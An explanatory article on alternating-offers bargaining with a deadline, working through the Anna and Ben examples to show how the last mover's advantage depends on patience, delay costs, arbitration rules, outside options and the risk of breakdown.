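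Game Theory 101's *Alternating Offers*, a short teaching page on the four-offer game, explains that both sides know what deal they would reach later, so they can agree on a matching one today and avoid the loss from delay. Battigalli's *Bargaining with Alternating Offers* (2023) attributes immediate agreement to impatience combined with complete information, meaning that the proposer knows the lowest offer the responder will accept. The argument fails if the proposer does not know this. For example, in a two-round game, Ben's discount factor is 0.9 but Anna believes it is 0.8. She offers him 80, he refuses because waiting is worth 90 to him, and in round 2 he takes everything. Anna gets nothing, whereas an offer of 90 would have left her with 10.

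In equilibrium, then, nobody makes the last offer, but it still determines the first. One way to see this is to change what would happen in round 3 and leave everything else as it is. Battigalli studies a game in which the parties make two offers, one each, and then receive a fixed default split if neither offer succeeds. Anna's opening share is

1 − δ × (1 − δ × d)

where d is her share of the default split. In the bicycle negotiation δ is 0.8 and Anna would take everything in round 3, so d is 1 and the formula gives 0.84. If round 3 imposed an even split, d would be 0.5 and she would open by asking for only 0.52. Losing half of a pie that the parties never get as far as dividing would cost her 32 of the 100.

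### Why there is only one solution

The equilibrium payoffs are unique because the last round is fixed. When the pie is perfectly divisible, the last round has only one equilibrium outcome, so each party has a single continuation value in the round before. Those values determine that round's outcome, and so on back to round 1. Mao shows that the equilibrium payoffs are unique for every fixed order of proposers, not just for alternating offers.

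This argument doesn't yet explain why an indifferent responder accepts. In round 1 of the bicycle negotiation, Ben gets 16 whether he accepts Anna's offer or waits, but in equilibrium he must accept. If he refused exactly 16, Anna would have no best offer, just as she would have none in the last round if he refused zero. Osborne shows this for the two-round game, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round of a longer game.

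Working round by round does not miss any profitable plan that covers several rounds. Suppose Ben refuses 16 in round 1, intending to hold out for 30 in round 2. He would then be offering Anna only 50, and she would refuse it to take 64 in round 3, leaving Ben with nothing. Osborne and Rubinstein (2023), in *Models in Microeconomic Theory*, prove that if no party can gain by changing a single decision, none can gain by changing several. If a party could gain by changing several decisions, the last of those changes would either be a gain in itself or be unnecessary. If it is unnecessary, the party can drop it and apply the same test to the last change that remains. In a game that must end, this process eventually reaches a single change that brings a gain, which contradicts the assumption. Backward induction therefore finds all the subgame perfect equilibria of such a game and nothing else.

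The result weakens slightly when offers must be made in small fixed steps, such as whole coins. Battigalli finds that the two-round game can then have several equilibria, but their offers differ by at most one step. He also considers a weaker standard, strong rationalizability, which roughly requires each party's choices to make sense given some belief about an opponent who also reasons well. Under this standard, an indifferent responder may refuse, so the parties may not agree at once.

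The size of the smallest coin matters much more when a round's delay costs less than one coin. Suppose Anna and Ben divide 100 coins over 1,001 rounds, with a discount factor of 0.999, and Anna makes the last offer. The formula gives her about 68 percent. But if Anna expects 99 coins next round, she values them at 98.9 now, so she rejects any whole number of coins below 99. This rounding up cancels the cost of delay in every round, and Anna gets at least 99 coins. The formula is reliable only when a round's delay costs noticeably more than the smallest coin.

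### When waiting costs nothing

If δ = 1, the recursion gives the proposer a share of 1, 0, 1, 0 and so on, counting back from the last round. The first proposer gets everything if T is odd and nothing if T is even, so the last mover always gets everything. Ozdaglar's lecture calls this the "Last Mover's Advantage."

Osborne and Rubinstein prove without the recursion that the last mover gets the whole pie. Suppose Anna is the last mover. She can refuse every offer Ben makes and ask for the whole pie every time she proposes. If he has not given in by the last round, he will accept then, because he gets nothing by refusing. Anna loses nothing by waiting, so no equilibrium can give her less than the whole pie.

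Different sequences of offers and replies can lead to the same unique equilibrium payoffs. In the two-round game with Ben as last mover, Osborne finds two equilibrium plans for Ben's first reply. He either refuses every offer or refuses every offer except the whole pie. Anna can open with any offer, since she ends up with zero either way. The parties may agree in round 1 or in round 2, and longer games allow still more paths. The argument for immediate agreement does not apply, because delay does not shrink the pie.

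Even slight discounting fixes the timing of the agreement. With δ = 0.99, the only equilibrium path is for Anna to offer Ben 0.99 in round 1 and for him to accept. Her payoff rises only from zero to 0.01.

### Common mistakes

In round 2 of the bicycle negotiation, Ben keeps a share of 0.2. That is a share of a pie of 80, so it is worth 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16 of the first pie of 100, and Anna keeps 0.84 in round 1. The easiest mistake is to subtract 0.2 directly from 1, which treats Ben's share as a share of the first pie and gives Anna only 0.8.

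The opposite mistake is to discount twice. Fatima and colleagues write every offer in amounts that are already discounted, so in a two-round game with δ = 0.9, the last mover's offer to keep everything appears as 0.9. A reader who takes this for a share of the second-round pie and multiplies by 0.9 again will conclude that Ben would accept 0.81 in round 1. If Anna offered him 0.81, he would refuse it, because waiting for round 2 is worth 0.9 to him.

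The University of Waterloo notes contain an error in an intermediate line for the round before the last. The line discounts the responder's amount before subtracting it from the undiscounted pie, and then discounts the difference. With the bicycle's numbers, it would give Ben 0.8 × (100 − 64) = 28.8 in round 2, instead of the correct 0.8 × (100 − 80) = 16. The next expression and the final result are correct. Checking that the two parties' amounts add up to that round's pie catches this kind of slip. Here 64 and 28.8 add up to 92.8, but the pie is only 80.

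Naming the wrong last mover usually causes a much larger error than an arithmetic slip. For example, "an offer and up to three counteroffers" means four rounds, not three. If Anna opens and δ is 0.9, counting three rounds leads her to ask for 0.91 when she should ask for 0.181. It is also a mistake to treat Ben as the last mover in a three-round game because he gives the final yes or no, since Anna makes the last offer. If the rules let one party make several offers in a row at the end, the extra offers change nothing because, as Mao points out, that party takes everything with the first one.

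When the parties' discount factors differ, it is also easy to use the wrong one. In the two-round game where Anna's is 0.9 and Ben's is 0.5, using Anna's in round 1 gives her a share of 0.1 instead of 0.5.

A party who refuses an offer makes the next one, but does not gain power by refusing. The proposer's share in the bicycle negotiation is 0.84, then 0.2, then 1, but the proposers are Anna, Ben and Anna in turn. Anna's own share of the pie is 84 percent in round 1, 80 percent in round 2 and 100 percent in round 3. If Ben refuses her offer of 16, he becomes the proposer, but the most he can get is still 16, and Anna gets 20 less. He gains by refusing only when she has offered him less than 16.

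## How the length of the negotiation and the parties' patience change the advantage

When both parties have a discount factor δ of 0.9 and the deadline is after T rounds, the opener's share is above the Rubinstein share of 0.526 by δ^T/(1 + δ) if the opener also makes the last offer, and below it by the same amount if not. Each extra round multiplies this amount by δ, so a distant deadline changes the share less than a near one. Anna opens in every row of this table, which uses the same δ.

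| Rounds allowed | Last mover | Effect of the deadline on Anna's share | Anna keeps | Ben gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Ben | −0.184 | 0.343 | 0.657 |
| 11 | Anna | +0.165 | 0.691 | 0.309 |
| 20 | Ben | −0.064 | 0.462 | 0.538 |
| 21 | Anna | +0.058 | 0.584 | 0.416 |
| 50 | Ben | −0.003 | 0.524 | 0.476 |
| 51 | Anna | +0.002 | 0.529 | 0.471 |
| No last round | None | 0 | 0.526 | 0.474 |

Going from 10 rounds to 11 changes Anna's share by 35 of the 100. Going from 20 to 21 changes it by 12, and going from 50 to 51 changes it by about 0.5.

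The pattern follows from calculating backward from the deadline. In the last round the proposer keeps the whole pie, which is 0.474 more than the Rubinstein share. One round earlier, the responder can claim 0.9 of that excess, so the proposer keeps only 0.10, which is 0.426 less than the Rubinstein share. One round before that, the proposer keeps 0.91, which is 0.384 (0.9 × 0.426) more than the Rubinstein share. With each round further from the deadline, the excess alternates between the proposer and the responder and shrinks by a tenth.

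The more patient the parties are, the more rounds it takes for the deadline's effect to become small. With a discount factor of δ = 0.9, the effect halves about every 6.6 rounds and drops below 1 percent of the pie at 38 rounds. With δ = 0.99, it takes 69 rounds to halve and 390 to drop below 1 percent. With δ = 0.5, it drops below 1 percent at seven rounds.

If the parties' discount factors differ, the deadline's effect on the opener's share is multiplied by δ1 × δ2 for every two rounds added to the negotiation, and the share approaches a limit that depends on who is more patient. With discount factors of 0.9 and 0.8, the opener's share over a very long horizon is 0.714 if the opener is the more patient party and 0.357 if the opener is the less patient one.

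### Opening is a separate and smaller advantage

Even with no last round, the opener gets slightly more than the other party. When δ is 0.9, a refusal would destroy a tenth of the pie, and the party making the offer can keep part of what an immediate deal saves. The opener's lead is (1 − δ)/(1 + δ) of the pie, which is about 5 out of 100 when δ is 0.9 and about 0.5 when δ is 0.99.

The last mover's share consists of this ordinary share plus the effect of the deadline:

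- 1/(1 + δ) + δ^T/(1 + δ) if the last mover also opens
- δ/(1 + δ) + δ^T/(1 + δ) if the other party opens

In the ten-round game, Ben gets 0.474 of the pie as the party who does not open, plus 0.184 for making the last offer. As the parties become more patient and δ approaches 1, the advantage of opening shrinks to zero and the last mover's share grows toward the whole pie.

As the negotiation gets longer, the advantage shifts from the party who makes the last offer to the party who makes the first. If Anna opens and Ben makes the last offer, Ben gets more than half in any game of up to 28 rounds when the discount factor δ is 0.9. Anna gets more than half in games of 30 rounds or more. If both are more patient, with δ at 0.99, Ben stays ahead until the game reaches 528 rounds.

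Allowing the parties to commit to a share can also reverse the opener's advantage. Miettinen and Perea study a game with a deadline in which a party can make such a commitment at a small cost that rises with the share. As the horizon lengthens and this cost approaches zero, the outcome approaches the Rubinstein division with the roles reversed, so the opener gets δ/(1 + δ) and the other party gets the larger share.

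### Rubinstein's theorem

The 0.526 for a game with no last round comes from the theorem that Rubinstein proved for bargaining without a deadline. If the parties have constant discount factors, δ1 for the opener and δ2 for the other party, the only subgame perfect division gives the opener

(1 − δ2) / (1 − δ1δ2)

and the other party accepts at once. With equal discount factors this simplifies to 1/(1 + δ).

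To check that this division is an equilibrium, suppose δ = 0.9 and each party always asks for 0.526 and accepts 0.474 or more. If Ben refuses Anna's opening offer of 0.474, he will get 0.526 in the next round, which is worth 0.9 × 0.526 = 0.474 now, so he gains nothing by refusing. If Anna asks for more than 0.526, he will refuse. The same holds in every later round.

Showing that no other division works is harder. Rasmusen (2001) explains that Rubinstein's own proof is difficult because it covers far more than constant discount factors. It applies to any preferences that meet a short list of conditions. One condition, as Binmore and colleagues describe it, is that the more a party gets, the more compensation it needs for waiting.

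Shaked and Sutton (1984) give a much shorter proof in *Involuntary Unemployment as a Perfect Equilibrium in a Bargaining Model*, which is about a firm that can switch, with some friction, between rival workers. The version here assumes that both parties have the same δ. Let M and m be the tightest upper and lower bounds on a proposer's share across all subgame perfect equilibria. Because there is no last round, the game is the same at the start of every round except for who proposes, so M and m are the same in every round.

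1. A responder who refuses becomes the next proposer and can get at most M, which is worth δM now. The responder therefore accepts anything above δM, so the proposer can secure as close to 1 − δM as it likes. Hence m ≥ 1 − δM.
2. The same responder can count on at least m in the next round, worth δm now, and so refuses anything below δm. A proposer whose offer succeeds keeps at most 1 − δm. A proposer whose offer fails gets even less, because the other party then takes at least m of the next pie and leaves no more than δ(1 − m). Hence M ≤ 1 − δm.
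3. Subtracting one inequality from the other gives M − m ≤ δ(M − m). Since δ is below 1, the gap between M and m must be zero.
4. With M = m, the two inequalities become m = 1 − δm, so m = 1/(1 + δ).

Ray uses the same argument, with separate bounds for each party, to derive the formula for unequal discount factors. The result also rules out delay. A proposer whose offer is rejected gets at most 0.9 × 0.474 = 0.426, which is less than the 0.526 available immediately, so a proposer never makes an offer that will be rejected.

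Working backwards gives a more intuitive explanation of why only one share survives. If a guess about what the proposer will keep in round 3 is wrong by some amount, using it to calculate the proposer's share in round 1 multiplies the error by δ², or 0.81 when δ is 0.9. Working forwards from round 1 to round 3, the error must be divided by δ², so it grows.

Suppose someone claims that Anna can get 0.60 in round 1. Ben will accept 0.40 only if he expects no more than 0.444 in round 2. Anna will settle for the remaining 0.556 in round 2 only if she expects 0.617 in round 3. By the same reasoning, she must expect 0.639 in round 5, 0.924 in round 17 and 1.017 in round 19, which is more than the whole pie. A claim below 0.526 fails because it eventually requires a proposer to keep a negative share.

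A deadline makes other shares possible by cutting this chain short. In the 11-round game, Anna's opening offer gives her a share of 0.691, and the share she can claim rises each time she proposes, reaching 1 in round 11, the last round. A later deadline brings the opening share closer to 0.526. Binmore and colleagues state more generally that if the game without a deadline has a unique equilibrium outcome, the outcomes of games with ever later deadlines converge to it.

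### When delay costs a fixed amount per round

The argument depends on whether the loss from delay is proportional to a party's expected share or fixed. A discount factor reduces the expected share by a fraction, so it takes more from a large share than from a small one. A fixed loss, such as a lawyer's daily fee, is the same whatever the party expects to win. Rubinstein also solved the game for fixed losses, where one party loses c1 per round and the other c2.

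With no deadline, any difference in the parties' costs per round of delay, however small, decides who gets nearly the whole pie. The opener takes everything if their cost is lower than the other party's, but gets only c2, the other party's cost, if it is higher. For example, if Anna opens and each round of delay costs her 2 and Ben 1, Ben would take all 100 in round 2, which is worth 99 to him now. Anna therefore offers him 99 and keeps 1.

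A deadline delays this result. Suppose each round of waiting costs Anna 1 and Ben 2, and Ben makes the last offer. In a two-round game, Anna has to offer Ben 98 and keeps 2. Every two additional rounds raise her share by 1, the difference between their costs.

| Rounds allowed, with Ben as last mover | Anna, who opens, keeps | Ben gets |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 98 |
| 10 | 6 | 94 |
| 100 | 51 | 49 |
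| 198 or more | 100 | 0 |

The last mover's advantage here falls by a constant amount with each additional round until it reaches zero, whereas under discounting it falls by a constant proportion and never quite reaches zero.

If each round costs both parties the same amount, the last mover's advantage does not shrink as the negotiation gets longer. Suppose each round costs each party 1. Ben, as last mover, gets 99 when Anna opens and 100 when he opens, whether the deadline is two rounds away or two thousand. Likewise, in the lawsuit where each side paid 1 a day, the settlement was 80 or 81 on every day of the talks, and a longer negotiation would not have changed it.

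With equal fixed costs, carrying a guess back two rounds leaves its error unchanged, so this process doesn't rule out wrong guesses. Without a deadline, many divisions can then be subgame perfect equilibrium outcomes. Binmore and colleagues add that if the common cost is at most a third of the pie, some of these equilibria include refused offers, and the resulting delay need not become negligible even when the time between offers does. They use this to question the idea that rational, fully informed bargainers must reach an efficient deal when bargaining costs almost nothing.

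### Faster offers before a fixed date

So far we have measured the horizon in rounds, with each added round adding delay. Real deadlines are usually dates. If a contract expires in a year, the parties could exchange two offers or two thousand before then, and one might expect more frequent offers to eliminate the advantage of making the last offer.

It does not. Let the deadline be τ years away, and let r be the annual discount rate, so that a payoff τ years from now is worth a fraction e^(−rτ) of its face value today. If the parties fit T equally long rounds into that time, each round's discount factor is

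δ = e^(−rτ/T)

As T grows, δ approaches 1, but δ^T always equals e^(−rτ). Faster bargaining adds rounds and makes each one cheaper, and these two effects cancel. Putting both facts into the last mover's share gives the limit

(1 + e^(−rτ)) / 2

The opener has no advantage in this limit. The results below use a discount rate of 5 percent a year.

| Time to the deadline | Value today of 1 paid at the deadline | Last mover's share | Other party's share |
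|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 0.996 | 99.8% | 0.2% |
| 1 year | 0.951 | 97.6% | 2.4% |
| 10 years | 0.607 | 80.3% | 19.7% |
| 50 years | 0.082 | 54.1% | 45.9% |

The limit is also a good approximation when offers are infrequent. With a one-year deadline, the last mover gets 97.5 percent if there are only two rounds in the year and 97.6 percent if there is one round every day.

Under the formula, the party that doesn't move last gets half of what would be lost by waiting until the deadline. If the parties are dividing a million dollars and the deadline is 30 days away, a month's delay would cost about 4,100 dollars, so that party gets about 2,050. The parties take turns proposing, so each gets half of what they save by avoiding the delay, and the last mover also gets everything that would remain at the deadline.

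The last mover's advantage is modest when the pie loses most of its value before the deadline. For example, if the pie is a cargo of fish that loses value at a rate of 5 percent a day, 78 percent of its value would be gone after 30 days, so under the rule the last mover gets only 61 percent. The advantage is much larger when the deadline is near and the pie keeps its value.

The same limit appears in a more general setting in Imai and Salonen's *A Characterization of a Limit Solution for Finite Horizon Bargaining Problems* (2012). Their main model picks the proposer at random in each round, but they also describe the case in which one party always has the last say. When the pie is a sum of money that both parties value in proportion to its size, the outcome is a weighted average of the last mover's ideal outcome (the whole pie), with weight e^(−rτ), and an even split, with the remaining weight.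 Imai and Salonen write in one sentence that a lower discount rate moves the result towards the even split, but the formula implies the reverse, since a lower r raises the weight on the last mover's ideal outcome.

Unequal patience changes both the long-run split and the speed of approach. If offers follow each other very quickly and there is no deadline, Binmore and colleagues show that the parties divide the pie in inverse proportion to their discount rates. A party with a rate of 5 percent facing one with 10 percent gets two thirds. With a deadline, the last mover's share is

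s + (1 − s) × e^(−(rL + rO)τ/2)

where rL is the last mover's rate, rO is the other party's, and s = rO/(rL + rO) is the last mover's share without a deadline. A last mover who is twice as impatient as the other party, at 10 percent against 5, still gets 95.2 percent with a one-year deadline. If the rates are the other way round, the last mover gets 97.6 percent. With a one-year deadline, then, patience hardly matters compared with who speaks last. With ten years the two figures are 64.8 and 82.4 percent.

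Parties who value extra money less as they get more of it behave like impatient parties. If Anna's payoff is the square root of the money she receives, a discount factor of 0.9 on that payoff has the same effect as a discount factor of 0.81 on the money. Imai and Salonen's solution gives her a third of the pie if her opponent's payoff is the money itself, both have the same discount rate, and the deadline is very far away. As last mover with one year to go and a discount rate of 5 percent, she would get 95.2 percent, the same share as the impatient party above.

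All of these limits depend on money being finely divisible. If offers come so fast that a round's delay costs less than the smallest coin, as in the game with 100 coins and 1,001 rounds, the last mover keeps almost everything, even if the deadline is ten years away.

### Why the order of the limits matters

Two well-known results are both correct, though they seem to contradict each other. The last mover takes nearly everything if the parties are almost perfectly patient, and patient parties split the pie almost evenly if the horizon is very long. A table of the last mover's share, for the case where the last mover also makes the first offer, shows how both can hold.

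| δ | 11 rounds | 101 rounds | 1,001 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.691 | 0.526 | 0.526 |
| 0.99 | 0.952 | 0.685 | 0.503 |
| 0.999 | 0.995 | 0.952 | 0.684 |
| 0.9999 | 0.9995 | 0.995 | 0.952 |

Along any row, adding rounds lowers the share towards 1/(1 + δ), which is close to a half when δ is close to 1. Down any column, the share approaches the whole pie as the parties become more patient. With 1,001 rounds it first dips from 0.526 to 0.503, because the opener's lead shrinks before the deadline starts to matter. The share tends to exactly one half if the number of rounds goes to infinity before δ goes to 1, but to the whole pie if δ goes to 1 first. In the second case, adding rounds afterwards changes nothing, because a party who loses nothing by waiting can wait through any number of rounds.

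Along the diagonals, the number of rounds T and the discount factor δ rise together. The last mover's share stays near 0.952 as the game goes from 11 rounds at δ = 0.99 to 101 at 0.999 and 1,001 at 0.9999, because δ^T is nearly constant. A calendar deadline has the same effect, since splitting a year into more rounds raises both T and δ. *Finite Horizon Bargaining and the Consistent Field* (Gomes, Hart and Mas-Colell, 1997) studies what happens as the horizon goes to infinity and the cost of delay goes to zero. According to Imai and Salonen's summary, the outcome depends on how quickly the horizon grows relative to how quickly the cost of delay falls.

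Predicting the split requires comparing the time to the deadline with the time it takes for delay to destroy a large part of the pie, so it is not enough to know that the parties are "almost perfectly patient." At 5 percent interest, a delayed payment loses half its present value in about 14 years, so almost any deadline in ordinary business counts as near. Treating such a negotiation as if it had no last round, because there is time for hundreds of offers, would put the last mover's share near one half when the calculation gives over 95 percent.

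### An ending that favours neither party

The size of the advantage also depends on what happens at the deadline. In the basic game, the last round is a take-it-or-leave-it offer, so the last proposer can take everything that remains. In *Nash meets Rubinstein in final-offer arbitration*, Yildiz replaces this offer with an arbitrator and finds that a game with only three dates produces exactly the Rubinstein share.

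In final-offer arbitration, the arbitrator has to pick one of the parties' own offers and cannot choose a compromise. American public employers and professional baseball use it to settle disputes over pay. Yildiz assumes that the arbitrator picks the offer with the higher product of the two parties' payoffs, which was John Nash's criterion for a bargaining solution. When the parties divide a sum of money, that is the offer closer to an even split. The game runs as follows:

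- At date 0, Anna submits an offer. Ben accepts it or waits.
- At date 1, Ben submits his own offer. Anna accepts it or waits.
- At date 2, the arbitrator imposes one of the two offers, and chooses Ben's in a tie.

Both parties discount payoffs by the same factor δ per date, so with δ = 0.9 a payoff at date 2 is worth 0.81 times as much as the same payoff at date 0.

Backward induction starts with the arbitrator. Suppose Anna asks for 0.7. Ben can reply with an offer that leaves her 0.3, which is just as close to an even split, so the arbitrator would choose it. Anna knows this and accepts Ben's offer at date 1. Ben gets 0.7 one date late, worth 0.63 to him at the start, so he rejects the 0.3 that Anna first offers him. Asking for 0.7 therefore leaves Anna with 0.3 one date late, worth 0.27 to her at the start.

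If Anna asks for a more modest share, x, Ben has to leave her at least 0.9x instead of undercutting her with a more even offer, because she could wait a date and let the arbitrator impose her own offer. Ben's best reply therefore leaves her the smaller of 1 − x and 0.9x. These are equal when x is 1/(1 + δ), or 0.526. At that point Ben's reply would leave Anna 0.474 and give him 0.526 one date late, which is worth 0.474 now. Anna has just offered him the same amount, so he accepts.

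If Anna asks for more, the other party refuses, as it does when she asks for 0.7, and if she asks for less, she gets less. In the ordinary game at the same δ, she would keep 0.91 with three rounds and 0.10 with two. An extreme demand is strongest in an ordinary last round, where the responder can only accept it or destroy the pie. With this arbitrator, the other party can make a slightly fairer offer and win.

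The result holds only if the parties make their offers one after the other. If they submit them simultaneously, both propose the arbitrator's ideal split, which here is half each. The result also depends on the arbitrator's preferred split. If the arbitrator instead chose the offer closest to 40 percent for Anna, her opening share would fall from 0.526 to 0.432 by the same calculation.

Yildiz also adds ordinary rounds before the arbitration. If the arbitrator chooses between the last two offers, the opener still gets the Rubinstein share, however long the negotiation is. The ending already gives that share, so the recursion has no error to carry back and gives the same share in every earlier round. Parties who want a deadline that favours neither of them could therefore adopt this procedure, provided they are about equally patient and the arbitrator judges as Yildiz assumes.

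Another version has no fixed date, and a party who has just refused an offer may either file for arbitration or continue to negotiate. The opener again asks for the Rubinstein share, and the other party accepts. Filing is worth exactly as much to the responder as continuing to negotiate, so the right to file adds nothing to either party's bargaining power.

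## Adding walk-away payoffs, the risk of breakdown and an uncertain last proposer

So far we have assumed that both parties get nothing if they fail to agree, that talks cannot break down before the deadline, and that both parties know who makes the last offer. Real negotiations often violate all three assumptions. The backward calculation still works without them, because each change affects only what a party can expect after a refusal.

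### What the parties get without a deal

Suppose Anna and Ben have two rounds to split a pie worth 100 in round 1 and 80 in round 2, and Ben makes the last offer. If Anna gets nothing without a deal, she has to offer him 80 in round 1 and keeps 20.

Now suppose Anna could buy a similar bicycle from another seller if the talks fail, which would be worth 30 to her in first-round money. In round 2 she would refuse anything less than 30, so Ben offers her 30 and keeps 50. In round 1 she therefore only has to offer him 50, and she keeps the other 50. Her share rises by the full 30 because her walk-away payoff reduces what Ben can get by waiting.

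Ben's walk-away payoff usually makes no difference. Even if he could sell to someone else for a gain of 30, he would do better to make Anna an offer she accepts in round 2. The last mover gives the responder a share equal to their walk-away payoff and keeps the rest of the last pie, so a higher walk-away payoff normally helps only the party who will not make the last offer. The exception is when the two walk-away payoffs add up to more than the last pie, as in the bottom row of this table.

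| Anna's walk-away payoff | Ben's walk-away payoff | Result if they reach round 2 | Division in round 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | Anna 0, Ben 80 | Anna 20, Ben 80 |
| 30 | 0 | Anna 30, Ben 50 | Anna 50, Ben 50 |
| 30 | 30 | Anna 30, Ben 50 | Anna 50, Ben 50 |
| 30 | 60 | No deal: Anna 30, Ben 60 | Anna 40, Ben 60 |

In the last case, the parties would need at least 90 between them to make a deal in round 2, but the pie is only 80. Both would walk away, so Ben accepts 60 in round 1.

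An alternative that becomes available only at the deadline matters less the further off the deadline is. If it is worth a fraction w of the last round's pie, it adds δ^(T−1) × w to the first-round share of the party who does not move last. With δ = 0.9 and w = 0.3, it adds 27 of the 100 in a two-round game, 12 in a ten-round game and 0.2 in a fifty-round game.

### Options a party can take during the talks

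If another buyer is standing by, Ben can leave before the deadline whenever Anna makes him a poor offer. In a one-round game this has the same effect as a walk-away payoff, and Anna has to match what the other buyer would pay. In a longer game Ben can either leave now or refuse and keep bargaining, so Anna has to offer him as much as the better of those two options is worth.

In the three-round bicycle negotiation, the pies are 100, 80 and 64, and Anna makes the last offer. The other buyer would give Ben a gain of 10 in round 1. That gain shrinks at the same rate as the pie, so it is worth 6.4 in round 3, and Ben can take it only when he is replying to an offer.

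- Round 3: Anna has to leave Ben 6.4 and keeps 57.6.
- Round 2: Ben offers Anna 57.6 and keeps 22.4.
- Round 1: Ben can get 10 by leaving or 22.4 by carrying on, so Anna offers him 22.4.

Without the other buyer, Ben would get 16. The option to deal with that buyer is worth only 10, and Ben would never use it in round 1, but it raises what he gets by 6.4 because it protects him in round 3. If the option were good enough, the calculation would take a different form.

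| Value of Ben's option in round 1 | What Ben gets by carrying on | What Anna offers him in round 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16 | 16 |
| 10 | 22.4 | 22.4 |
| 30 | 35.2 | 35.2 |
| 50 | 48 | 50 |
| 60 | 54.4 | 60 |

The switch comes when Ben's walk-away payoff is 44.4, the share he would get as the second party in a game with no last round, δ/(1 + δ). Below that, he would rather wait than leave, and the payoff affects the first offer only through the last round. Above it, he would rather leave at once, so Anna has to match the payoff in full.

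Adding rounds weakens the first effect. In a 21-round game, the option of 10 would add only about 0.1 to Ben's payoff. Osborne shows that with no deadline it adds nothing, because an option changes the equilibrium only if it is worth more than the party would get without it. If it is worth more, the other side matches it exactly. Economists call this the outside option principle.

Many economists had instead treated an outside option as the payoff from disagreement, which would make even a poor option valuable. Binmore, Shaked and Sutton (1989), in *An outside option experiment*, tested both approaches in the laboratory, and the outside option principle predicted the results well compared with the older method.

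The principle is less reliable when the outside option is itself a bargain with someone else. *Bargaining Foundations for the Outside Option Principle* considers a seller who can deal with one of two buyers, without a deadline. If the bicycle is worth 100 to one buyer and 60 to the other, and everyone is very patient, the principle predicts a price of 60. The price is 60 if strategies depend only on the current state of the bargaining, but if they can also depend on its history, any price from 50 to 100 can be a subgame perfect outcome.

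### Income while the talks continue

Some payoffs accrue only during a dispute. A firm may keep selling from stock during a strike, or Ben may rent the bicycle out until Anna buys it. Suppose the rent is worth 5 to him, in first-round money, for each round that ends without a deal, including the last.

- Round 3: Ben would get 5 by refusing, so Anna offers 5 and keeps 59.
- Round 2: Ben offers Anna 59 and keeps 21.
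- Round 1: Ben would get 5 in rent and then 21 by refusing, so Anna offers 26.

The rent raises Ben's payoff by 10. Three rounds of rent total 15, but only the rent from rounds 1 and 3 counts, because in those rounds he decides whether to accept Anna's offer. In round 2 he makes the offer, and Anna has no reason to compensate him for the rent he loses when she accepts it.

Rent differs most clearly from an option to leave when the deadline is very distant and both parties are very patient. With rent worth 20 in total if they never agree, Ben gets that 20 plus half of the remaining 80, or 60. If he could instead leave for a single payment of 20, he would get 50, the same as with no alternative. This is because he can collect rent while bargaining but must stop bargaining to take the payment.

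Sloof's *Finite horizon bargaining with outside options and threat points* (2004) combines the two kinds of payoff in a game with a deadline. The threat to delay an agreement weakens as the deadline approaches, so it usually determines the offers in early rounds, while the threat to leave determines those in later rounds. Both can affect the division the parties agree on at the start. If neither party could gain by leaving, the result is exactly a weighted Nash bargaining solution.

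### When the proposer can leave too

The outcome also depends on whether a party can leave right after the other side refuses its offer. Suppose there are two rounds again, with pies of 100 and 80, and Ben moves last. Anna can buy from another seller, which is worth 10 to her in round 1 and 8 in round 2.

If Anna can leave only when replying to Ben, he leaves her 8 in round 2 and keeps 72. She therefore offers him 72 in round 1 and keeps 28. But if she can also leave as soon as Ben refuses her first offer, she would, because 10 now is better than 8 later. Ben would then get nothing by refusing, since the talks would end before he could make the last offer, so Anna can keep the whole 100.

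Anna's threat to leave works only if she expects little from staying. If there were a third round in which she made the last offer, she could expect 64 by staying and would not leave for 10. Ben would know this, and he would get his usual 16. In this example, Anna gets 100 when Ben is due to make the last offer and 84 when she is.

Sloof (2005), in *Opting Out*, tested a related prediction by comparing "bazaars", where only the responder can leave after a refusal, with "high-tech markets", where the proposer can leave as well. In theory, the first proposer gets much more in high-tech markets, because the responder can no longer threaten to delay. The results matched the predictions once Sloof allowed for a sizeable group of participants who disliked unequal shares.

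With no deadline, a proposer's right to leave can also make the outcome uncertain. Watson's *On the Outside-Option Principle with One-Sided Options* reports Osborne and Rubinstein's condition for this. With δ = 0.9, the option has no effect if it is worth at most 0.426 of the pie, which is what the proposer can expect from carrying on. Above that, there are generally several equilibria, all giving the proposer more than the option is worth. A deadline removes this uncertainty, as in the basic game, except when leaving and staying are worth exactly the same.

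### The risk that talks break down

Talks can end even if neither side chooses to end them, for example because a thief takes the bicycle or a regulator blocks the sale. To include this risk, we multiply the responder's payoff from the next round by the probability that the round takes place, which gives the payoff's expected value.

Suppose the pie is 100 in round 1, 80 in round 2 and 60 in round 3, and Anna proposes in rounds 1 and 3. If Ben refuses in round 1, round 2 takes place with probability 0.9. If Anna refuses in round 2, round 3 takes place with probability 0.5. If bargaining breaks down, both get nothing.

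- Round 3: Anna proposes and keeps 60.
- Round 2: by refusing, Anna would have a 0.5 chance of 60, worth 30 on average. Ben offers her 30 and keeps 50.
- Round 1: by refusing, Ben would have a 0.9 chance of 50, worth 45 on average. Anna offers him 45 and keeps 55.

If both later rounds were certain, she would offer him only 20. The two risks work in opposite directions.

| Chance of round 2 after a refusal | Chance of round 3 after a refusal | Anna's first offer to Ben |
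|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 20 |
| 0.9 | 1 | 18 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 50 |
| 0.9 | 0.5 | 45 |

A risk of breakdown hurts the player who would have to take that risk by refusing an offer. The risk after round 1 hurts Ben, and the risk after round 2 hurts Anna, who can make the last offer only if the talks survive.

The alternating sum from the basic game still works if each pie is multiplied by the probability of reaching its round. The players reach round 2 with probability 0.9 and round 3 with probability 0.45, so Anna gets 100 − 0.9 × 80 + 0.45 × 60 = 55. The last mover's advantage therefore shrinks as the last round becomes less likely.

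The last-mover advantage can shrink to almost nothing. In *Backward Induction or Forward Reasoning?*, Berninghaus, Güth and Schosser (2012) based an experiment on this model, using games of two to five rounds. In the five-round game, the first proposer also makes the last offer.

| Round | Pie | Chance that the round takes place after a refusal | Offer to the responder | Proposer keeps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
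| 5 | 20 | 0.7 | 0 | 20 |
| 4 | 29 | 0.5 | 0.7 × 20 = 14 | 15 |
| 3 | 42.5 | 0.6 | 0.5 × 15 = 7.5 | 35 |
| 2 | 72 | 0.5 | 0.6 × 35 = 21 | 51 |
| 1 | 100 | certain | 0.5 × 51 = 25.5 | 74.5 |

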